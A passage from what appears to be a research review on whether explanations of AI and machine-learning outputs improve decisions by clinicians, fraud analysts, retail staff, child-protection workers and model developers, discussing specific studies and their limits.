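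The best result for explanations among clinicians comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a diagnostic quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

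Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those with no AI. The short answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. Scores were 7.2 points higher with the step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's mistakes.

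Their figures on wrong advice don't support that conclusion well. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time with the short answer, so they were no better at rejecting errors with the reasoning. They followed correct advice somewhat more often, but they also received more of it, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate (16 right out of 20, compared with 15).

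To remove that advantage, the researchers looked only at the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, the radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, which is no longer a clear difference. The radiologists still did better with the reasoning when the researchers used all the cases and adjusted statistically for the AI's accuracy. The format may well have helped, but the study doesn't separate the effect of better explanations from that of better advice well enough to say how much.

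The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses. The comparison is rough because the AI erred on different cases in different formats, but the gap is large. The result is also surprising because doctors learn to reason by listing possible diagnoses.

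### Agreement and accuracy

Many studies of clinicians measure whether an explanation makes them accept or trust a model, but not whether their decisions improve. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to order before an operation, saw a model's recommendation and then decided again. They accepted the recommendation most readily when it came with both SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms, and less readily when it came with SHAP values alone or with no explanation. When asked whether they would want to use the system often, they gave the version with both an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the recommendation alone.

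In the experiment, SHAP values persuaded clinicians more when someone explained them in medical terms, but the results don't show whether the clinicians ordered the right amount of blood more often.

A study can also measure accuracy without testing what happens when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, to keep the study short. They acknowledge that wrong advice could have hurt performance. When all the advice is right, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their accuracy.

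In studies that included wrong AI advice, explanations have mostly not kept doctors from being misled by it. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* describes an experiment in which clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The AI recommended either the drug that five specialists had scored highest or the one they had scored lowest, with various explanations. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not prevent the bad recommendations from misleading clinicians.

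Reviews of such studies find no consistent pattern. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This tally shows that explanations do not dependably help, but it is a poor estimate of the average effect because it gives a small, weak experiment the same weight as a large one.

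The same review covers ten studies of trust, and their results were also mixed. Trust rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in three. Some of the falls were desirable because the AI was explaining wrong advice. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reports that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. But a change in trust means little without a check of whether the model was reliable.

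### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians say they want explanations, so Lipton's complaint that nobody had asked the doctor is no longer true. According to *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of research on what clinicians want, they care more about why a model gave a particular output than about how it works in general. They most often want to know which features of the patient's case led to the output and how much each mattered. They also want to know how certain the output is and to see similar cases.

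In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, staff who treat heart disease liked SHAP for a quick overview and thought it would often be enough. They also wanted counterfactual explanations available for predictions that looked doubtful. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default, with the counterfactuals a click away. Five said that trust in such a system grows slowly through continued use, and that explanations can support this process but can't replace it.

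In another set of interviews, 14 critical care clinicians in Australia valued explanations mainly in complex or unfamiliar situations, and only if the explanations were clear, plausible and something they could act on. Requiring plausibility is understandable, but it can mislead. The intensive care doctors who dismissed implausible inputs may have been rejecting a bad model, or a good one that relied on a real pattern they didn't know about.

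These are statements about what clinicians expect to find useful. In the experiments, such opinions were a poor guide to what affected their decisions. They are better evidence of what will get clinicians to try a tool, which has to happen before it can help anyone. Designers can also act on requests for certainty or for similar cases, because these are specific enough to build and test. Some of what doctors want isn't an explanation. For example, the intensive care doctors in the dosing experiment rated randomised trials as more important than observational evidence in deciding whether to use an AI system.

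### In working hospitals

On-screen experiments leave out most of the information a doctor normally has, such as the patient's appearance, the nurse's opinion and the memory of recent false alarms. Studies of tools in daily use fill part of this gap, but they can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

In a study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina examined three radiology departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to look for breast and lung cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons, which left the radiologist less certain.

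Only the lung cancer specialists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. They worked to understand how the tool's finding related to their own reading of the scan. Radiologists in the other two departments did not, and the AI had little influence on their decisions.

This study is the best evidence for the plea in Lipton's essay, because some doctors did not accept answers that came without reasons. But the lung specialists managed with a tool that also gave no reasons, by going back to the scan. None of the tools offered explanations, so the study doesn't show whether explanations would have changed what the other two departments did.

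A team of developers and clinicians at Duke University took the opposite approach with Sepsis Watch, a system that uses a neural network to warn of sepsis in the emergency department. The team agreed with clinicians on what should count as sepsis, built the model from Duke's own patient records, and kept asking staff how it was working, but didn't try to make the network readable. Mark Sendak and colleagues described the project in 2020.

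Specialist nurses watched the warnings, looked through the patient's record and telephoned the doctor, who remained free to disagree. The doctor therefore heard about the patient from a colleague who could answer questions. Such a call gives the doctor facts to check, which is part of what designers expect an explanation to do. The nurse can provide these facts without explaining what the network computed.

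In a 2022 study, Katharine Henry and colleagues interviewed doctors and nurses who used another sepsis warning system, at Johns Hopkins. Most had no deep understanding of machine learning and did not need one to trust the system. They relied on their experience of its warnings, validation studies and the endorsement of experts they respected. They also valued being able to overrule the system, and saw it as a partner to their judgement rather than a replacement.

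*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a questionnaire study using simulated cases, similarly concluded that a model's performance and clinicians' prior views of AI matter more to adoption than how the model displays explanations.

These accounts show that doctors can accept a model without an explanation of it. Many acted on a model they couldn't interpret when they had a track record, a trusted colleague and the patient's own data to go on. But adoption doesn't show that a system helped. Interviews with users also miss people who gave up on it, and the developers of Sepsis Watch were describing their own project.

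No known trial has measured how an explanation alone affects patients. The experiments with written cases come closest to isolating the explanation's effect, but the decisions in them did not affect real patients. The San Diego sepsis study followed patients, but it had no group that got the warning without an explanation.

### When the model is right more often than the doctor

People who argue for explaining a model to a doctor usually assume that the doctor can judge the explanation. That assumption is weaker for diagnosis than it was when Lipton wrote. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and Microsoft published a study of it in Science in October 2026. The system works through a case in steps, using several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They propose diagnoses, ask questions, order tests, challenge one another and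 track the cost of the tests.

On 304 of the hardest cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists, and a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), relays the objection that specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. The study was also a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients, as *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on research with real patients. Still, a gap of more than 30 points on ordinary emergency cases is too large to dismiss.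 The study compared the AI with doctors, however, and did not test whether giving doctors explanations changes how they perform.

Suppose a generalist who would be right on 36 of 100 hard cases sees the answers of an AI that is right on 83. If she overrules the AI on 20 cases picked at random, she loses about 17 correct answers and adds about 7, so the total drops to about 74. Now suppose an explanation helps her find most of the AI's errors, so that 14 of the 20 cases she overrules are ones the AI got wrong. She loses 6 correct answers and adds about 7, so the total rises to about 84, only one more than the AI gets alone. Even this gain assumes that she does as well on the cases the AI got wrong as on the rest.

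Overruling the AI improves a doctor's accuracy only on cases where the AI is less likely than she is to be right. When the AI is generally more accurate than the doctor, an explanation that only lets her compare its reasoning with her own may do harm if it leads her to overrule correct answers. Spitzer and colleagues report that in the step-by-step experiment, GPT-4 alone already outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its help.

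Explanations could still help by getting doctors to accept more of the AI's correct answers. The primary care physicians who missed much of the benefit of the AI's accuracy could have gained a great deal this way, but written reasons did not lead them to accept more correct answers. A plain record of how often the AI and physicians like them had been right on similar patients might work better, and it would not make the AI's mistakes sound as convincing.

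Even when the AI is the better diagnostician, an explanation can help the doctor by pointing her to an input worth checking, as with the slipped oxygen sensor. If a diagnosis depends on the patient never having travelled, she can ask him. She can check this fact better than the AI can, even if she would never have thought of the diagnosis.

The explanation can also identify a test that would confirm or rule out a diagnosis. A generalist who has never seen a rare infection can't judge an argument that her patient has it, but she can order a blood test. Fok and Weld's rule favours this kind of explanation, which differs from the heat maps and rankings of inputs that researchers have often tested on clinicians.

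## What happened when companies and public agencies gave staff explanations?

Outside medicine, few researchers have studied how explanations affect staff doing their own jobs. The studies below come from fraud review, retail and child protection, and none shows that explaining a model's reasoning led to better decisions. Most could not have shown it, because nobody compared the same advice with and without the explanation.

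### Fraud analysts with real payments

The exception is a pair of experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed card payments to a large online retailer. The retailer's fraud model gives every payment a risk score. The retailer automatically approves payments with low scores, about 82%, and rejects those with high scores, about 3%. Analysts decide on the rest by looking at the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history.

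*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment. The analysts reviewed 1,300 past payments that the researchers already knew to be genuine or fraudulent. For the first 200 they saw only the payment details, and for the next 200 they also saw the risk score. For the remaining 900 they also saw an explanation from one of three feature attribution methods, SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. The explanation listed six inputs, in red if they raised the risk score and in green if they lowered it.

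The score made the analysts faster but seemed to mislead them, as their accuracy fell from 62% without it to 51% with it. Guessing would have done about as well, because Jesus and colleagues had chosen a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. Adding explanations appeared to reverse much of the fall, raising accuracy to 57–60%. This recovery was not statistically significant, and the initial fall would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

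Several of the same researchers then worked with a team at Carnegie Mellon on a more realistic experiment. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used a sample with 15% fraud, the actual rate among the payments that analysts review. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. Each condition had 500 payments, and two conditions used placebo explanations. One placebo listed inputs at random, and the other listed irrelevant inputs, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

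Amarasinghe and colleagues also weighted mistakes by how much they cost the retailer. After talking to the analysts, they assumed that letting through a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, including penalties and the later fraud it encourages. They assumed that blocking a genuine payment of $100 costs about $80, because the customer may pay with another card and will probably come back. They added up these losses and divided them by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in, including customers' future purchases.

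A more accurate analyst can therefore still lose more revenue. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if all payments were the same size, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, while the analysts lost between 9% and 12%.

| What the analysts saw | Correct (2021) | Seconds per payment (2021) | Correct (2022) | Revenue lost (2022) | Seconds per payment (2022) |
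|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 60 | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Details, score and random inputs | not tested | not tested | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | not tested | not tested | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

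In the second experiment, only the score helped analysts. They were faster and more accurate with it than without it. They lost about as much revenue either way, because the score mainly stopped them from blocking genuine payments. None of the explanations clearly changed revenue losses. Analysts took 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP than with the score alone, and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. They were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it. Those differences could be due to chance, but they show how a researcher who looked only at accuracy might have picked the wrong method.

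The times for 2022 include an assumed ten minutes for every payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it, and this difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Referrals account for only about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added, so most of that delay came from the analysts' own work on the payment.

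Explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They could tell that something was wrong with the placebo explanations, which showed random inputs, and rated that information much lower. Yet their decisions were about as good with the placebo explanations as with real ones.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model was picking up the same signals as the analysts, so neither the score nor the reasons for it gave them much new information. The analysts' accounts may explain why the explanations took time. One stopped using them when they didn't make sense. Another read them carefully and double-checked them, perhaps more thoroughly than anyone would with a queue of live payments. The analysts thought the explanations would be more useful if the software used them to bring the relevant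 details together on the screen.

The two experiments probably gave different results for the score partly because of the artificial fraud rate, but nobody can be sure because the researchers changed several things at once. In the first experiment, half of the payments were fraudulent and analysts caught only between a quarter and just over a third of those, so missed fraud made up about a third of all their decisions. Analysts who were used to seeing mostly genuine payments would look much worse in that sample than they were at their job.

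The second experiment provides better evidence, but it is still small. The partner organisation had only three analysts, and each condition contained about 75 fraudulent payments. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and about 40% with each kind of explanation. The drop was not statistically significant, but it would matter to a retailer if real. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with explanations after the plain score. Practice should have made them faster by then, so it can't explain why they slowed down. It may explain why the random inputs, which came near the end, delayed them so little.

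The analysts also did not find out which of their decisions were wrong. They receive regular feedback in their normal work, and with it they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading.

### A readable model and an opaque one

Tapestry, the American company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators to decide how many of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment there with two models that recommended quantities. For half the decisions, allocators received advice from a model they could read, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received advice from a machine learning model they could not read. According to Brown's *Why employees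 are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, a summary published by MIT's business school, the machine learning model used sixteen weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays.

When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the opaque model's advice and got better results with it. Where the opaque and readable models were about equally good, overruling the readable one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

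The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers, to find out why. When the readable model recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out how it had reached the number. They made up a story that connected the sales figures to the recommendation, decided that the model had missed something, and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the allocators understood the process less well than they thought. They couldn't do this with the opaque model, and it reassured them that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

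Readability may not explain the whole difference, because the colleagues' involvement may also have contributed. Brown quotes the researchers as saying that the combination of this involvement and the model's opacity made allocators accept the advice. The experiment can't separate these two effects, and the models also used different data.

Suppose a shop sold 20 coats in each of two ordinary weeks and then 60 during a promotion. A readable model that weights the latest week at 50% and the earlier weeks at 30% and 20% recommends sending 40 coats. An allocator who understands the model and knows the promotion is over can see that the promotion inflated the recommendation, and correctly overrule it by sending about 20. She would have less reason to overrule a model that already accounts for promotions, whether or not she could read it.

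DeStefano and colleagues say the two models performed similarly, which partly answers this objection. But models that are equally accurate on average can still make different kinds of mistakes, and allocators who know about promotions will spot some kinds more easily than others. Judging by the sales figures, the allocators seem to have overruled the readable model too often, though some of those decisions may have been right.

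A cleaner test would give everyone the same model and describe it only to some of them. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues ran such a test in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a laboratory study in which 609 online participants ordered bread for an imaginary shop. People followed the AI's recommendation 45% of the time when they knew little about how it worked, but 36% of the time when they received a full account of its purpose and inner workings. They would have earned about 10% more, on average, by always following it. This supports the idea that seeing how a model works can make people overrule it, though the task was very different from an allocator's job.

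Both the allocators and the participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments could read the model and still could not tell when it was wrong. The results seem to conflict because the two groups erred differently. The apartment participants, who were worse at correcting a model when they could see its weights, had overlooked something odd about the apartment, while the allocators were looking for faults and thought they had found them.

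### What Zara told its managers

Managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara overruled a tool that had done well in a trial. A manager for each country decides every week how far to cut prices in the end-of-season sale. In 2008 the company tested software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue over the whole sale. It raised sale revenue by 5.8% in two countries, and Zara gradually introduced it everywhere else.

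Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied Zara managers' pricing decisions in seven sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. In the first sale, managers followed 61.0% of the tool's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in countries where a franchise did. When they departed from a recommendation, they mostly cut the price further than the tool advised. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

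Before the software arrived, managers cut the price of anything that would not sell out before the end of the sale. They seem to have kept using this rule of thumb. For every extra week the stock would take to run out, they were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the software's recommendation.

Clearing the shelves and maximising revenue can require different prices. Suppose a shop has 100 coats that normally cost €50. At €30 it would sell 80 and take €2,400. At €20 it would sell all 100 but take only €2,000. The old rule would set the price at €20, but the tool would recommend €30. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so they had no financial reason to prefer clearing the shelves. But the software prominently displayed stock and speed of sales, as the old weekly reports had.

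Zara made two changes to the screen. In summer 2011 the screen began to show the measure the tool was maximising, which is revenue from the sale as a percentage of the initial stock's value at full price. In the example, this figure would be 48% at the higher price and 40% at the lower one. This change had no significant effect on how often managers followed the tool.

A manager who sees the number 48 may not know whether it is good. In summer 2012, Zara therefore began showing managers their own figure for the same products in the same week of the previous year. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with managers in the other countries.

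Neither change explained why the tool had recommended a particular price. A manager who wanted to know why she should not reduce the price of the coats would have learned nothing from them about the demand forecast or what the tool predicted would happen at €20. She could already enter a different price and see a new revenue forecast, which is close to a counterfactual explanation, and managers had this feature the whole time they were ignoring the tool's advice. The new figures showed her the tool's objective and how well she was meeting it.

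The evidence that the reference point worked is suggestive at best. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so no group went without it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared franchise managers with the managers of Zara's own shops, who also saw the change and had helped request it. If the change affected them too, the true effect on franchises could be larger than 9.5 points.

Adherence rose by 15 points among franchise managers who had been in the lowest quarter for adherence and by about 5 among those in the second-lowest quarter, but fell by almost 5 among those in the top quarter. The reference point may have most helped the managers who had ignored the tool most. But people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next, so the same pattern would appear even if the new screen had no effect.

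By Zara's measure, revenue was higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. The researchers disguised the figures to protect the company, so the size of the increase is not public. Products, customers and the managers' experience had also changed, and Zara had expanded from 56 countries to 84, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the reference point. Even with the reference point, managers followed fewer than 70% of recommendations on average.

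### Scores and factors in child protection

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker must decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has helped by combining hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that someone will report the child again or that the authorities will remove the child from home. If the risk of removal reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

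For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the county's records to work out what the scores should have been. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. Workers were less likely to follow a score that was wrong by more than a little, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval.

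The workers did this with only a score and no explanation of it. But they had heard the call and could check the family's records. If the records showed many earlier reports and the score was low, they had reason to doubt the score without knowing how the model worked.

A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, whether or not it reflected the child's actual danger. The study therefore shows that workers were not simply following the scores, but not that their own judgments of danger were more accurate.

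An explanation might have made the fault easier to find. The software often returned a zero when the record contained information, so a list of the inputs behind a score could have shown "no earlier reports" for a family that the worker knew had several. Someone would still have had to compare the list with the record, and nobody tested this in Allegheny.

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed a display of this kind for a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. They worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors, who usually met in teams and spent five to ten minutes on a case. The teams spent much of that time identifying and weighing facts that made abuse more or less likely, such as the child being very young or having a trusted adult in their life. The county's new model was a weighted sum, but the developers had trained it on 461 inputs, too many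 to work through in ten minutes.

The researchers built five displays and concluded that the most useful was a list of the factors that had raised or lowered a case's score. This is plausible, since the list resembles the discussion the teams were already having. Thirteen of the professionals tried the software in a formal study. The researchers established what the professionals found useful and how to present it, but did not measure whether the software improved their decisions.

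That would be hard to measure, whereas a retailer can count its unsold coats. If a team decides not to investigate, the county records the report and may offer the family services, but it may never learn whether the child was in danger. Whether a child is removed from home also depends partly on the team's decision, because removal can only follow an investigation.

### Is it good when staff follow the advice?

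The cases differ in what the organisation told its staff, which matters for judging whether an explanation had any effect. They also differ in what staff already knew, and this bears on whether staff should have followed the model more.

| Workplace | What staff saw besides the advice | What staff might know that the model didn't | Did anyone compare the same advice with and without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
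| Fraud review | Six inputs behind each score | Apparently little | Yes |
| Tapestry | A formula simple enough to follow | Promotions and holidays, which the readable model ignored | No, the two models gave different advice |
| Zara | The tool's goal, then last year's result | Occasional local events and trends | Only before and after the change |
| Allegheny County | Nothing about the reasons for a score | What the caller said, and the correct records | No |
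| Colorado county | Factors behind each score | Details in the written report of the call | No |

The researchers who studied Zara and Tapestry treated adherence as good, with some reason. Zara's pricing tool had raised revenue in its trial, and Tapestry's sales suffered when allocators overruled the readable model. But even a tool that is better on average will sometimes be worse than the person using it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied people's changes to prices set by an algorithm and found that the changes can reduce profit but vary a great deal in quality.

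Suppose a tool's price earns €2 more than the manager's own price on four products out of five, and €5 less on the fifth. A manager who always follows the tool gains an average of €0.60 per product. One who follows it on a random 80% of products gains €0.48. A manager who also follows it 80% of the time, but overrules it only on the products where its price earns less, gains €1.60, which is more than three times as much for the same adherence.

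Child protection workers were never meant to follow the score in every case. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it measures only one of the things that should affect the decision. A worker may trust the score completely and still decide against an investigation, for instance because the county has just carried one out. While the fault lasted, an explanation that made workers more likely to follow every score would have led them to follow more of the faulty ones.

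The fraud experiment avoided the problem by measuring lost revenue and time, which was possible because the researchers already knew which payments were fraudulent. Where nobody knows the right answer, organisations can at least look for recurring mistakes in the cases where staff overrule the model. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes one. After a product sells out, staff tend to order less of it than the automatic system proposes, and the shop's performance suffers. Staff probably order less because sales look low for a period when the shelf was empty, even though more customers wanted the product.

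A note on the screen saying that last week's sales were low because the shelf was empty would address that mistake directly. A general ranking of the inputs behind the proposed order might not include that information. Zara's second change addressed a specific mistake, unlike the lists that the fraud analysts received. The company had seen that its managers were focusing on stock when they should have been looking at revenue, and it changed the screen to correct that.

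## Do explanations help developers find and fix faults?

Unlike Zara's managers, who could overrule a price but not change the tool that recommended it, developers can change the model itself. One useful explanation could therefore improve every later prediction. The best-known example of developers finding a fault through an explanation comes from a project on pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the networks assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time on one set of records, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which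 uses a weighted sum of facts about the patient.

The project also tested a system that learned rules people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The researchers asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk, but thought the pattern in the records was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

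The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have endangered asthmatic patients by sending them home. The asthmatic patients in the records had survived because hospitals had admitted them.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. For instance, pregnant women might also receive prompt care, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression over the networks. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

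The rule clearly changed the researchers' decision, but it is less clear that the new decision gave a better result. Caruana and colleagues don't compare how patients would have fared under the two models, and the safer choice was less accurate on past cases. The corrected weight was also partly a guess, because few asthmatic patients had gone without intensive treatment and the records couldn't show how dangerous that would be.

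Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer kind of readable model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model consists of graphs showing how each input, and a few pairs of inputs, affect the risk, and its prediction is based on the sum of those effects. An expert can delete or redraw any graph. Readability did not reduce accuracy on these records. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, which people can't read.

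The new model learned the asthma pattern again. Its graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before editing the graphs. Another graph had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Hospital staff had apparently entered zero for any normal rate.

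Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, while a doctor is deciding what that care should be.

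The case is good evidence that a readable model can expose a fault nobody was looking for. It is much weaker evidence about post-hoc explanations, because the researchers found the rule in the readable model and drew a conclusion about the neural networks without explaining them. A table of death rates by illness would also have revealed the asthma pattern, although someone would have had to think of making one.

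### What developers report

Some of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had used post-hoc explanations to find faults in their models. One company was developing software to recognise drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers used heat maps to check that the smile detector relied on the mouth. The heat maps showed that a second detector, for raised cheeks, also relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could learn this from a small set of videos, but they found no useful way to combine the heat maps from 100 million frames.

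An insurer had less success with a method that finds the past customers who most influenced a prediction. It wanted to find drivers similar to the one it was pricing, but the method often picked the same few highly unusual drivers, who affected every prediction.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and distinguished people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use them. These groups also used explanations to compare their ideas of how a model worked, and to build trust in one another and in the model. This can be worthwhile even if nobody finds a fault, but there is a risk that people will misread an explanation and be reassured by it.

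In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well 11 data scientists at a large technology company read such explanations. Each was given a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had a readable model of the kind Caruana and colleagues used, and five had SHAP charts for an opaque one. The researchers had built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each.

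| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for a tenth of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, which might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few errors shown to suggest an improvement | 8 of 11 |

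Participants noticed about 2.5 problems each. This count is generous because Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, and participants could doubt a model trained on data from 1994 without seeing a chart. The first four problems were in the data, and the average participant noticed only one of them. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7. One participant couldn't explain the spike in income at age 38 but still decided that it made sense.

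Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in a chart explaining a single prediction.

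More experienced participants were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants read the readable model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. But everyone had an explanation tool, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed more or fewer problems without one.

These studies are six or seven years old, though *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with news recommendation engineers, still cites Bhatt and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues on how engineers use explanations. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method and 11% as including a study with users. The researchers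 checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22.

About 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit, such as debugging, so most of those claims can't be based on a study with users. That isn't always a weakness, because a researcher who uses an explanation to repair a model can show that the repaired model makes fewer errors. But this doesn't establish that other developers would find the same fault.

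Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. 44.1% said the explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and 32.4% said they had helped moderately. But 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

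These percentages are less precise than they look. The 44.1% figure represents 15 of the 34 respondents, and the share among all such users could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. That range assumes a random sample, but people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. Only six respondents worked in industry.

Fifteen people in the survey did not know how to check an explanation, and 26 said explanations had helped at least moderately, so at least seven must have said both. They may be right that explanations helped, since a developer can repair a model and test whether it has improved without checking the explanation that suggested the repair. A ward doctor rarely gets such clear feedback. But respondents weren't asked for evidence that their models had improved, and Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists could be confident while missing most of the problems.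 The survey is therefore better evidence that people value explanations than that explanations help them find faults.

### Faults that nobody suspects

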